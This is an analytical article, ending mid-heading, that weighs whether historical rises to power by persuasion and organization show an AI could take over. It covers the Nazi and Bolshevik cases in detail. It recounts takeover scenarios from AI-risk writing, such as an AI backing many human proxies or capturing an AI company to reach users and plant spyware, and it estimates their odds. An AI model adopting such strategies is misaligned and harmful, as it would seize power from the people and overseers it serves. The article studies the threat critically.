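# Historical rises to great power from minimal resources through persuasion and organization

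## What is the argument from history, and what would it take to support it?

Several of the most powerful governments and largest religions in history began as small groups with little money, no territory and no army. Adolf Hitler joined a fringe party in Munich in 1919 and became chancellor of Germany in 1933. Vladimir Lenin spent most of the years from 1900 to 1917 in exile abroad, but led a Russian government by the end of 1917. Christianity started with the followers of an executed preacher in a Roman province and became the religion of the Roman state before the end of the fourth century. Historians disagree about how much of this success came from the leaders' words and methods, and how much from war, economic collapse, violence, rich patrons and luck.

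Some writers on AI risk now cite the same cases as evidence that a machine with no body, no soldiers and little money could come to rule people by talking to them and organizing them. They worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the two are linked because systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world in which they are fully in control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists persuasion among the capabilities relevant to such an outcome, alongside deception, autonomous planning and the ability to evade oversight.

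### The argument and its premises

A recent version of the argument appears in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 forum post that grew out of a conversation between the writer and a friend. The friend held that there is mostly an "efficient market for power". Societies react to attempts on them and push back, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next. The writer answered by pointing to powerful figures such as Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon Bonaparte: "if he could do it so can an ASI". (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.) In the writer's scenario, the AI exercises power through a human proxy, or more realistically a portfolio of proxies, whom it picks and helps to take over a country. The writer does not expect events to go this way, because an AI would probably have faster routes, but uses the historical examples to establish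 the minimum an AI could do.

Earlier writers had also used historical rises to power as a lower bound on what an AI could do. Alexander (2016), in *Superintelligence FAQ*, wrote that Hitler had used his oratory and his grasp of people's darkest prejudices to take over a continent, and asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to do worse. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued similarly from the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century, who started with a tiny share of the world's resources and, in Kokotajlo's account, won in large part by diplomacy. Kokotajlo added that the cases are suggestive but do not prove anything about AI.

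Written out in steps, the argument from political and religious movements has three premises:

1. People with few resources have come to rule states or mass followings mainly by persuasion and organization.
2. Advanced AI would match or exceed those people in the skills that mattered.
3. An actor who sets out to do what they did can repeat it on purpose.

Therefore an advanced AI could gain power in this way.

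Because of the word "mainly", premise 1 requires more than the undisputed facts that Hitler made speeches and Lenin built a party. Speeches and party-building must also have contributed most to their rise to power, so the premise is false if the decisive help came from a source that no speaker or organizer controlled.

Part of premise 2, which is about AI, has been tested experimentally. Clark (2026) reported in the AI newsletter *Import AI 462* on a study by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. Across four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, AI systems were better than expert humans at changing people's views on policy and how much they gave to charity. The humans matched the AI only when the researchers artificially constrained it. This is strong evidence about text conversations, but founders of movements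 needed their followers to do more than change an opinion or make a donation, and to keep doing it for years.

The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* has a useful scale for the gap. Its lower rungs are a persuader worse than a good salesman and one about as good as a salesman. Above them is the "charismatic leader", modeled on Hitler, Rasputin and Steve Jobs, who can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would never otherwise have chosen. The case for thinking AI can reach that rung is that some humans have reached it, with some people, in some places, some of the time, though the post also raises the possibility that such leaders owed their effect to their situation. The historical argument doesn't require anything higher on the scale, such as a form of words that makes anyone do anything, which is why *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* has "slightly" in its title. It does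 also require skill at organization, which a persuasion experiment doesn't measure.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives several reasons for premise 3. Hitler and Lenin both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, although Bonaparte, according to a footnote, was more of an opportunist. An explicit, ruthless desire for power on that scale is rare in the general population but much less rare among dictators, which suggests that the dictators sought power deliberately and did not just come into it by chance. It is also possible to destabilize a stable society, and the paper interprets much of Leninism as advice on how to do this. One objection is that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, but the paper replies that an AI can also fail for years until a chance comes.

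The argument needs a further step to reach its conclusion. If a proxy takes over a country, the proxy has power, and the AI has it only as long as the proxy obeys or the AI can do without him. The writer answers that twentieth-century dictators could order the building of whatever infrastructure and weapons they wanted (Stalin got the atomic bomb), and that an AI with that much at its command could build what it needed to stop depending on people. The writer adds that modern surveillance should make it easier for a future dictator to control subordinates. Evidence about how movements rise, such as the history of Lenin's party, would not settle whether this step holds.

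### Possible, likely, reliable

"An AI could gain power this way" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength:

- **Possible.** A rise of this kind can happen. The chance is above zero.
- **Likely.** A skilled attempt would probably succeed.
- **Reliable.** A sufficiently skilled actor could bring it off at a time of its own choosing, with little risk of failure.

One true case proves only the first claim, that such a rise can happen. Suppose historians agreed on every detail of 1917 and concluded that Lenin started with next to nothing and won by persuasion and organization. The chance of success for a person of his ability in his position might still have been one in two or one in ten thousand, since a single success is consistent with either figure. The case is also about human beings, so applying its conclusion to an AI requires premise 2.

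Getting from "possible" to "likely" requires counting the attempts that failed, because a list of winners alone can't give a success rate (survivorship bias). It also requires some idea of why the winners won. If they were much better at persuading and organizing than the losers, an actor with still more skill should have better odds. If winners and losers had similar skills but different circumstances, extra skill helps less, and the human success rate is a better guide to the AI's.

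"Reliable" is a stronger claim still. It requires that the actor can either succeed without a favorable crisis or create one. An actor that waits for a crisis may well gain power eventually, but it can't choose when. So the reply that an AI could be as patient as Lenin supports the claim that it would be likely to gain power sooner or later, but not that it could do so reliably in the sense used here.

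The writers' claims differ in strength. Kokotajlo draws the weakest conclusion, that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, and so a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* starts from the same point ("we know it is possible because humans have done it") but also rejects the objection that nobody could engineer such a rise reliably. It argues that smarter actors need less luck, and that an AI could back many proxies and then give more support to those who make progress. It accepts that most people with such ambitions fail.

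A portfolio of proxies is the most direct way to get from a low success rate to a high one. If each proxy has an independent chance *p* of taking power, the chance that at least one of *n* proxies succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent, a hundred proxies give about a 63 percent chance, and three hundred give about 95 percent. These figures assume independence. If every proxy needs the same lost war or the same depression, they mostly succeed or fail together, and a hundred proxies are little better than one. The benefit of a portfolio therefore depends on how far the historical movements relied on events they did not cause.

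### Five inputs and one test

Judging how much of a movement's success came from persuasion and organization requires identifying what else might have contributed. Five inputs cover most of what historians argue about in these cases. The test for each is whether the movement would have failed without it.

| Input | What it covers | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe, want or do by communication, without force or payment | Would the movement have failed if its speeches, sermons and newspapers had moved few people? |
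| Organization | Binding followers into a body that recruits, assigns tasks, raises money and acts together | Would it have failed if the same sympathizers had remained a loose crowd? |
| Coercion | Getting compliance by violence or the threat of it | Would it have failed if its members had never used or threatened force? |
| Outside backing | Money, arms, protection or office from people who already hold power | Would it have failed if those people had given it nothing? |
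| Opening | A crisis or accident that the movement did not cause, such as a war, a depression or a split elite, and that weakens those in power | Would it have failed if the crisis had not come? |

The test identifies which inputs were necessary, and several can be necessary at once. A party might have failed without its orators, and might also have failed without the depression. So it makes little sense to credit persuasion with 40 percent of a revolution and the war with 60, though one can still say which inputs the movement could have done without.

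The test can mislead when one source of support could have replaced another. If a party had two rich patrons and either would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, and someone applying the test carelessly would conclude that money did not matter. The remedy is to remove the whole input, in this case all outside backing, and leave the rest as it was. "Failed" also needs a time limit, because otherwise a defender can always say that a movement that missed one chance would have found another later.

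One input can also produce another. Armed followers are a means of coercion, but if someone recruited them through speeches, the coercion rested on persuasion. The same is true of a patron whom a leader persuaded to help. Such cases support premise 1 better than cases in which a foreign government supplied the guns or money for its own reasons. A crisis that the movement itself engineered is not an opening, and belongs under whichever input produced it. So premise 1 holds for a given movement if the movement would have failed without persuasion and organization, and if it either could have succeeded without the other three inputs or obtained them through persuasion and organization.

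Historians can't rerun history with one input missing, so they look at rivals who had the same input and lost, compare places that the movement's message reached with places it did not, or check the order of events (a party may have grown only after the economy collapsed, for example). Kokotajlo's essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque shows the method on a small scale. Readers objected that disease accounted for much of the success in the Americas, which implies that the conquests needed an opening. Kokotajlo at first limited the claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. The essay already contained the relevant comparison, since Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and without the help of plague or civil war. That is some evidence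 that a small force can succeed without such an opening, although Albuquerque wanted only ports, while Cortés and Pizarro wanted whole empires.

### Where the story starts

Whether someone rose to power from minimal resources depends on the date from which one counts. Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. When the final assault on the Aztec capital began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, according to the figures Kokotajlo gives. Cortés therefore had minimal resources if one counts from 1519, but if one counts from 1521, he won with an army roughly the size of his opponent's and more cannons.

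Both are accurate. The earlier date is the relevant one for premise 1, because the argument is about growth of the kind seen in the gathering of allies between 1519 and 1521. But an earlier date also leaves more time for crises, patrons and accidents to affect the outcome, and it means comparing the case with more obscure groups in the same position, most of which came to nothing. With a later date, the odds of success look good, but the resources are no longer minimal. An argument that combines the minimal resources of the early date with the good odds of the late one is mistaken, because it counts the same rise twice.

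A head count alone also leaves out other starting resources. Even in 1519 Cortés had steel, gunpowder and horses, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that Cortés's claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting him audiences and respect. The safest course is to set the starting date by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as the founding of the organization or the day the leader joined it, then list the members, money, arms and influential contacts on that date, and apply the same rule to movements that failed.

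The AI side of the comparison also needs a starting date. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a hypothetical AI that has won over the head of a leading AI company. Through that company, it can reach almost a billion chatbot users and slip spyware into code that runs nearly everywhere. At that point, the AI already has far more resources than Lenin had in exile. If the comparison starts before the AI has persuaded anyone, the argument also has to explain how it gains influence over the company.

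## How did the Nazi Party grow from a fringe group to the government of Germany?

The German Workers' Party was founded in Munich in January 1919. When Adolf Hitler joined that September, it had a few dozen members, almost no money and no weapons. Hitler was a thirty-year-old corporal with no profession. His one useful connection was to the army, which still paid him and had sent him to watch the party's meetings. He turned out to be the party's best speaker and took it over in 1921. By then it had renamed itself the National Socialist German Workers' Party (NSDAP, or Nazi Party).

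The party grew in Munich as the German currency collapsed, reaching about 55,000 members by late 1923, and it built up a uniformed fighting force, the SA or storm troopers. On November 8, 1923, Hitler tried to seize the Bavarian government, planning to march on Berlin next. The plan could work only if the army and the police joined him, but they didn't, and the putsch ended the next day when the police fired on his column. A court sentenced Hitler to five years in prison, which would have kept him there until late 1928, but he was out on parole by the end of 1924.

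In prison Hitler changed his method. Instead of staging another coup, he told a party fundraiser, "we shall have to hold our noses and enter the Reichstag", the national parliament. This went badly at first, as Selb and Munzert (2018) describe in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*. The authorities lifted their ban on the party in early 1925, but Hitler's speech at its relaunch so alarmed the Bavarian government that it barred him from speaking in public until March 1927. Most other large states also barred him, and attendance at Nazi meetings dropped. Prussia, by far the largest state, kept its ban until November 1928. The party won 2.6 percent of the vote in the national election of May 1928, less than five years before Hitler became chancellor.

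| Reichstag election | Nazi share of the vote | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | Economy at its peak, about 1.4 million unemployed |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | Depression under way, first austerity decree in July |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | About 5.6 million unemployed, a year after a banking crisis |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | New government easing austerity, first signs of recovery |
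| March 1933 | 43.9% | Hitler already chancellor, police and radio in Nazi hands |

The Nazis never won a majority in a national election against other parties, even in March 1933.

### What the party had built before the crisis

By the party's own count, membership was about 27,000 at the end of 1925, 109,000 at the end of 1928, 390,000 at the end of 1930 and 850,000 in January 1933. The party won only about 810,000 votes in 1928, so it had roughly one member for every seven voters. It had therefore built an organization that was large relative to its electorate before the depression began.

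Local branches did most of the party's daily work. *Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the branches recruited members and held regular meetings with local speakers, many of whom had learned public speaking through a correspondence course. Before the 1932 presidential election, the party held about 34,000 rallies, meetings and marches across Germany. Its staff also tracked which methods worked. An internal memo from 1932 recommended open-air mass rallies over meetings, posters and pamphlets because the Nazi vote had risen at polling places near a rally in Hanover. The party also changed its message when the old one failed. In Hamburg, it had tried to win over workers by attacking capitalism but recruited few of them. After 1929, a new local leader dropped most of the socialism, courted businessmen and held joint rallies with the property owners' association.

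The party could also recruit through groups that already existed. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth counted the clubs in 229 German towns and cities, from choirs and gymnastics societies to veterans' associations. People joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs per resident, whether the clubs were social or military. This is what one would expect if members brought in people they already knew, though towns with many clubs may also have differed from other towns in ways that no data set records. In German states with stable governments, however, having more clubs was not associated with faster recruitment.

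The SA carried out the party's violence and often marched through Communist neighborhoods to provoke fights. In July 1932, 7,000 storm troopers marched through a working-class part of Altona, next to Hamburg, and young Communists attacked them. Gunmen killed two SA men, the outnumbered police started shooting, and 16 bystanders died. Three days later the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used the bloodshed as a pretext to depose the Social Democratic government of Prussia, which controlled the biggest police force in the country. Selb and Munzert found that in 1930 turnout was 2.4 points lower in counties where Hitler had spoken than in comparable ones, which seems to have hurt the Communists most. They suggest that attacks on opponents around Nazi events kept some people from voting.

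### How many votes did speeches and marches win?

Between March 1927 and March 1933, Hitler made 455 public appearances before crowds totaling at least 4.5 million. In 1932 he flew from city to city in chartered planes, which no German politician had done before. German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler as a Campaign Speaker (Summer 1932)* repeats the common view that these techniques contributed to the party's success that year.

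Selb and Munzert tested that view with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places exposed to something with the change in similar places not exposed. They treated a county as exposed if its main town lay within ten kilometers of a speech. They estimated how likely Hitler was to visit each of about a thousand counties, based on the number of voters, the closeness of the contest for seats, the distance to an airfield, the strength of the local party, the travels of his fellow speaker Joseph Goebbels and a few other factors. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, leaving out places so near a speech that its effect might have spilled over, and compared how the Nazi vote had changed in the two groups from one election to the next. Hitler tended to speak in populous areas, where the party was growing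 more slowly, so a comparison without pairing would make his speeches look less effective than they were.

Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's appearances were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of eligible voters. The estimate for July 1932, when the party made its greatest gain, was negative. Bigger crowds and repeated visits made no clear difference. The only significant positive effect, roughly one to two points, was in the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, had cut the campaign to six days by decree and took no part in it. Hitler made 21 appearances but still lost, by 53 percent to 36.7.

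Hitler's speeches could explain little of the Nazi Party's growth. Its share of the vote rose by about 35 points between May 1928 and July 1932. Even if his speeches had added two points in every county in Germany, the top of the range for his best campaign, they would account for only about two of those 35 points.

Caprettini and colleagues got a more favorable result for marches. On April 17 and 20, 1932, about 13,000 people marched through Hamburg in Nazi columns, the second time by torchlight. The researchers used police files, newspapers and the city's address book to calculate the share of households in each of 622 voting precincts that lived within 200 meters of a route. They compared the Nazi vote in the two presidential rounds just before the marches with the vote in the three parliamentary elections after them. By their summary figure, the party gained almost two percentage points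 more along the routes than in the least exposed areas. Their main regression gives a smaller gain of about one point for a fully exposed precinct, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.6. The gain was still present in the March 1933 election.

Exposure to Nazi marches tended to lower the party's vote in precincts where it had less than about 29 percent and raise it where it had more. Among precincts that started at 35 to 40 percent, 77 percent of those exposed to marches rose past 40 percent at the next election, compared with 66 percent of the others. Among those that started at 15 to 20 percent, which were more working class, 38 percent of the exposed precincts rose past 20 percent, compared with 44 percent of the others.

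To test whether the marches' effect spread by word of mouth, the researchers used deaths from the 1918 influenza epidemic to estimate which parts of Hamburg had the most contact with each other. If deaths in two neighborhoods had risen and fallen together, their residents had probably mixed a good deal. Precincts with close ties to places that the marches had swung toward the Nazis also moved toward them, and by November 1932 this indirect effect made up about half of the total. This finding is less secure than the rest of the study because neighborhoods that mix are often socially alike and may change their votes together for reasons unrelated to a march. However, the result held up in a comparison with 500 simulated pairs of marches through similar streets, which makes that explanation less likely.

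Three things would make the speeches look weaker than they were, and may help explain why only the marches seemed to work. First, people chose to attend a speech, and many of them already supported the party, whereas a march went past everybody's window. Second, gains and losses can cancel out in an average, and the average for a county with some 41,000 voters hides more of them than the average for a precinct with 1,300. Third, word of mouth may have carried the effect of a speech into the unvisited counties used for comparison, since friends and relatives can still talk when they live ten kilometers apart.

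But the findings conflict less than they seem to. A one-point gain among people who lived within 200 meters of a march would almost disappear in a county-wide average, so Selb and Munzert could easily have missed it. Neither study found an effect anywhere near 35 points.

### What a local comparison cannot see

Both studies subtract any change that happened everywhere at once. If Hitler's fame had raised the Nazi vote by ten points in every county, including those he never visited, the estimated effect would be zero. The method also does not measure what he did for the party as an organization, such as keeping its factions together, attracting members or bringing in money. Selb and Munzert say that their results do not rule out effects on fundraising, recruitment or the party's image.

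Any nationwide effect was probably limited. The Nazis' own national newspaper sold few copies, most other papers were hostile or regional, and the party had hardly any access to radio. The 1928 election is also some evidence, though imperfect because Hitler could not yet speak in Prussia. He had been speaking freely in Bavaria for over a year, and the party still got only 2.6 percent nationally. Its vote rose sevenfold by September 1930, but Hitler made only 84 public appearances between the two elections, and most Germans who switched to his party in those years had never seen him in person.

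Radio gives a better idea of what mass persuasion could do, because political control of it changed. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) divides its history into three periods. Until 1929 the stations kept out of politics. From 1929 the government used them for news that favored the republic and kept the Nazis and the Communists off the air, though the Nazis got some airtime in the July 1932 campaign, according to a 2013 version of the study. After January 30, 1933, Hitler's government controlled the stations. The study calculated signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters, and compared places with good and bad reception as the content changed.

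By one estimate, the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2 percent, so broadcasts favorable to the republic reduced their vote by about four points. In March 1933, five weeks of Nazi broadcasting added an estimated 2.9 points, about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932. These effects are larger than any found for Hitler's speeches. But the Nazis benefited from radio, the most powerful medium in the country, only after they took office, and until then they had grown in spite of it.

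### The depression, and why the Nazis gained from it

German industrial output fell by about 40 percent from its peak. The crisis began after the Nazi Party's failure in the 1928 election, and the party's vote rose as the economy got worse. Its vote dipped in November 1932, when a recovery may have been starting. The timing matches closely, but five elections are not much evidence, and the United States had very high unemployment in the same years without a comparable turn to extremists. Unemployed Germans were also more likely to vote Communist than Nazi.

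*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) looks instead at the government's response. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. The cuts hit hardest in places that had relied most on national funds. Across about a hundred cities and a thousand districts, an increase of one standard deviation in austerity went with a Nazi vote share a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher. The link was strongest for cuts to health and welfare, and the party also did better where death rates had risen. To separate austerity from the slump that caused it, the paper compares neighboring districts on either side of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets. The link remained. After Brüning's last decree in December 1931, Hitler put out a pamphlet predicting that it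 would "help my party to victory".

The failure of two large banks in July 1931 shows how such hardship turned into Nazi votes. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) identified the cities where one of them, Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, had branches or lent to local firms. Incomes fell further in those cities than elsewhere, and the Nazi vote share rose by up to 2.9 percentage points more between September 1930 and July 1932. Where those cities had a history of anti-Semitism, in some cases dating to medieval persecutions, the extra gain was about six points.

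Dresdner Bank also failed and did similar damage to the local economy, but the Nazi vote did not surge in the same way where Dresdner had done business. The likely reason is that Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and the Nazi press blamed him for the crisis. *From Finance to Fascism* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that Goebbels, then the party's propaganda chief, told his staff right after the crash to present it as proof that the party had been right about the Jews.

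This is the best evidence in these studies that the party's message mattered. Two groups of cities suffered about the same loss, and the Nazis did better in the group where the loss fitted their story. It also suggests that the message depended on both hardship and listeners ready to believe it.

The bank failure, however, explains about as little of the national result as the speeches do. Fewer than half of the cities in the study had ties to Danatbank, so an extra 2.9 points in those cities averages out to only about 1.3 points across all of them, compared with an average Nazi gain of 17 points. Local comparisons miss most of the effect of a national depression, just as they would miss most of the effect of a national celebrity. The small effect of the speeches therefore does not show that the economy caused the rest of the gain.

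The Depression also does not explain why the Nazis gained more than other parties. The obvious choice for an angry nationalist voter in 1930 was the German National People's Party (DNVP), an older far-right party that shared many Nazi views and was several times larger in 1928. In September 1930 its vote fell by half, from 14.2 percent to 7, while the Nazis' rose from 2.6 to 18.3. The DNVP had split over whether to support Brüning's decrees. The Nazis opposed them, had never been in government and had branches ready to campaign. They had also gained respectability in 1929 by joining the DNVP and others in a referendum campaign against the Young Plan, a new schedule for Germany's war reparations. The crisis left millions of voters looking for a new party, and the Nazis' organization and message put them in a position to win many of them.

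### How Hitler became chancellor

The Nazis won 37.3 percent of the vote in July 1932 but did not take power, because President Hindenburg appointed the chancellor. Since 1930, chancellors had governed without a majority by relying on his emergency powers. Hitler demanded the post after the July election, and Hindenburg refused. In the November election the party lost two million votes, and it was short of money. In December Gregor Strasser, who had built much of its organization, resigned his offices. Many observers concluded that the Nazis would never govern.

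A quarrel among conservatives saved the Nazis. Papen had lost the chancellorship to General Kurt von Schleicher at the start of December and wanted to return to government. He had almost no support in parliament, while Hitler had a mass party but could not get Hindenburg to appoint him chancellor. On January 4, 1933, the two men met at a banker's house in Cologne and began to bargain. Hitler then campaigned hard for the January 15 election in the tiny state of Lippe, where the party won 39.5 percent of the vote and advertised the result as a comeback. Schleicher could not find a majority in parliament either, and he resigned on January 28 when Hindenburg would not let him dissolve it.

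Papen and others around President Hindenburg, including Hindenburg's son, persuaded him that a Hitler government would be safe because it would contain only two other Nazis and Papen would be vice-chancellor. Hindenburg appointed Hitler on January 30. The conservatives expected to run the government themselves, with the support of Hitler's popular following.

They had misjudged which posts mattered. Hermann Göring, one of the two Nazi ministers, took charge of the Prussian interior ministry and its police, which Papen had taken from the Social Democrats six months earlier. After a fire in the parliament building on February 27, the government suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders. Even with the police, the radio and the storm troopers on its side, the party won only 43.9 percent of the vote in the March 5 election and needed the DNVP's 8 percent for a bare majority.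 Later that month parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, and by the summer no other party remained.

### The five inputs

Would the party have failed to reach government by 1933 without each of the five inputs?

The Nazi Party almost certainly needed the depression, which it exploited skillfully but did nothing to cause, to create its opening. With the same leader, program and type of organization, the party had won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928, and nothing in the measured effects of its campaigning suggests that it could have made up the difference in a healthy economy.

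Hitler also needed outside backing to gain office, because he had no majority and the putsch had shown what happened when he acted without the state's consent. The Nazis were losing votes and in debt, and they might well have kept shrinking if Hindenburg had held out for a few more months. The backing was partly the party's own achievement, since Papen would not have sought a deal with Hitler in 1928, before persuasion and organization had helped the party win nearly twelve million votes. But the deal also depended on Papen's ambition and on a feud that Hitler had not started.

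Organization was probably necessary. The DNVP held similar views and collapsed during the same crisis, and the Nazis would have found it hard to absorb millions of new supporters without the branches and speakers they already had. Persuasion was necessary in that voters had to find the party's message attractive, as the contrast between the two banks suggests. The evidence does not support the popular idea that Hitler's speeches mesmerized the electorate. He may have mattered much more in holding the party together, though whether someone else could have done that is a separate question.

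The role of coercion before 1933 is harder to judge. Street violence frightened opponents and made the republic look helpless, but it also repelled some voters, and no study shows that the party needed it to reach 37 percent of the vote. Hitler did need coercion to turn his chancellorship in a coalition cabinet into a dictatorship.

Premise 1 of the argument from history, that people with few resources have won power mainly by persuasion and organization, therefore does not hold for the Nazis. They started with very little, and persuasion and organization were probably necessary to their rise. But they also needed a depression they had not caused and an appointment to office they had only partly earned.

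## How did the Bolsheviks take power, and what did their form of party contribute?

Vladimir Lenin took office by force, whereas Hitler needed a president to appoint him. Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, overthrew the government of Russia in October 1917, eight months after the fall of the tsar. A common explanation for their success is that Lenin had built a vanguard party, a disciplined, centrally led group of committed revolutionaries that leads a wider mass movement. If the party's design explains their success, the case is strong evidence for the power of organization, because other people can copy a design.

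### Lenin's plan for a party

The Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks emerged in 1903 as the two main factions of the Russian Social Democratic Labor Party, an illegal Marxist party. A year earlier, in the pamphlet *What Is to Be Done?*, Lenin had described the organization he wanted. Russian Marxists at the time had committees in many cities but no working national organization, and the committee in Kiev often didn't know what the one in Moscow was doing.

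Lenin's remedy, proposed in *Where to Begin?* (1901), was an all-Russian newspaper that would act as a "collective organizer". The historian Lars Lih (2010) explains in *Scotching the myths about Lenin's 'What is to be done'* how this was meant to work. Editors abroad would send the paper, *Iskra* ("The Spark"), to every committee and try to persuade each one to adopt a single program. The committees would also write reports for the paper and help smuggle and distribute it. This work would organize them around a national project before any national leadership existed to give them orders. After a year or so they would agree on enough to hold a congress and set up a central committee.

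This work needed people who did little else. In *What Is to Be Done?*, Lenin (1902) called for members to train themselves as "professional revolutionaries", and counted himself among the amateurs who had fallen short. "Give us an organization of revolutionaries, and we shall overturn the whole of Russia!" he wrote. Lih prefers the translation "revolutionary by trade", because Lenin meant the competence of a skilled worker, not the status of a doctor or lawyer. Members would divide the work, with one writing, another printing and a third distributing.

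They also needed secrecy, or *konspiratsiia*, which Lih defines as a set of practical rules for not getting arrested. Its purpose was to help the party reach more people. To tell the rest of Russia about a strike that only one town knew of, someone had to write a report, get it to the printers in Geneva and bring the printed copies back across the border without leading the police to the others involved.

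Democratic centralism, the rule that members may argue freely before a decision but must carry it out afterwards, came later. The phrase first appeared in a Menshevik resolution of November 1905, according to Weekly Worker's *Reclaiming democratic centralism*. Lenin defended a version of the rule in *Freedom to Criticize and Unity of Action* (1906). Lih's *Democratic centralism* (2013) found that the Bolsheviks used the phrase in only two periods, so it was not a slogan of 1917. They stressed the democracy in 1906–07, when Russia was unusually free, and the centralism in 1920–21, when they were running a state.

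### The party as a weapon

In *The Organizational Weapon* (1952), the American sociologist Philip Selznick gave the best-known account of how such a party could take power. He drew on Leninist writings and the records of official investigations into communists. His account centers on the "combat party", which isolates its members from outside influences, trains them and forbids disputes about its aims. This turns people who joined a voluntary association into agents whom the leaders can send wherever they are useful.

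The leaders send these trained members, or cadres, into organizations that already have a following, such as labor unions or veterans' groups. Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon* lists the cadres' four tasks there: to gain access, neutralize rivals for the leadership, make their own authority look legitimate, and mobilize the members for the party's purposes. In a union, for example, a small concealed group might fight harder than anyone for the union's demands, discredit the officials in its way, and take their posts. Soviets, the councils that Russian workers and soldiers elected in 1905 and again in 1917, would be ideal targets because their members already accepted the councils' authority.

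Blumer admired Selznick's book but thought it paid too little attention to the many cases in which these tactics failed. This is a serious gap in a theory of how parties win, because American communists used the same methods for decades and never came close to governing.

Lih also disputes the view that Lenin wanted a small elite to command the masses. Lenin's model was the German Social Democratic Party, a huge legal party with hundreds of publications and its own choirs and cycling clubs. He wanted to copy as much of it as the Russian police would allow, and to overthrow the tsar so that he could copy the rest. He expected ordinary workers to respond once they heard about the government's abuses, and blamed the underground for failing to tell them. In *'We must dream!'*, Lih calls it a myth that the 1902 pamphlet was the founding document of Bolshevism.

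What Lenin meant in 1902 doesn't settle how his party behaved in 1917. The vanguard thesis also has to account for Lih's point that the Mensheviks, the peasant-based Socialist Revolutionaries and even the liberals, so far as they had an underground, all adopted the idea of the professional revolutionary. Since the Bolsheviks' rivals shared this method, it cannot by itself explain why the Bolsheviks won.

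### A revolution the party did not start

Lenin's form of party achieved little in its first fourteen years. According to Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist biographer of Lenin, the whole Social Democratic party had only 360 members in St. Petersburg, the capital, in December 1903, and fewer than 300 at the start of 1905. A revolution that year nearly toppled the tsar and helped both of the party's factions grow. By January 1907 Lenin's Bolsheviks had 2,105 members in the city, no more than the rival Mensheviks, who had 2,156. The tsar's government recovered and drove both factions back underground.

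The First World War brought the next opportunity. By early 1917 Russia had suffered enormous losses, and people in the capital, now called Petrograd, were standing in long lines for bread. Lenin was in Zurich, where he told an audience of young socialists in January that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution.

They began a month later, on February 23, International Women's Day. (Dates here follow the calendar Russia used until 1918, thirteen days behind the Western one.) The socialist groups in Petrograd had planned leaflets, speeches and a demonstration or two. New Politics describes how women textile workers instead went on strike, marched past the larger factories and called on the men to join them. Within days the soldiers of the garrison mutinied, and on March 2 the tsar abdicated. Bolshevik workers took part, but their party had neither planned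 nor led the revolt.

Two authorities replaced the tsar. Liberal politicians formed a Provisional Government to rule until voters could elect a Constituent Assembly, which would decide the country's future. Workers and soldiers elected soviets, in which Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries at first had the majority. The Petrograd Soviet could in effect veto the government's decisions because the city's soldiers listened to the Soviet.

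The usual figure for Bolshevik membership on the eve of the revolution is about 24,000, in an empire of more than 150 million people. It comes from a later official estimate of 23,600, which is more precise than an underground party's records could justify. The figures for the rest of the year are no more reliable. *Condition of the Bolshevik Party* (1918), a report by Yakov Sverdlov, who ran the party's secretariat, is the source for two of those below.

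| Date | Figure the party gave at the time | Later Soviet estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1917 | None | 23,600 |
| April 1917 | 79,000 | 46,000 |
| August 1917 | About 180,000 | None |
| October 1917 | 400,000 | 350,000 |
| Early 1918 | At least 300,000 | 115,000 |

The lowest estimates probably leave out people who signed up in the excitement and never came back. Many local branches also still included both Mensheviks and Bolsheviks, which made it hard to tell who belonged to which group. But even 115,000 members would be nearly five times the total of a year earlier. By the party's own figures, more than nine in ten members in October had joined since February, which made veterans of the underground party a small minority. Most branches that answered a questionnaire in August said they relied mainly on local workers, many of them new to politics, and had few or no intellectuals.

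### From the April Theses to the Kornilov affair

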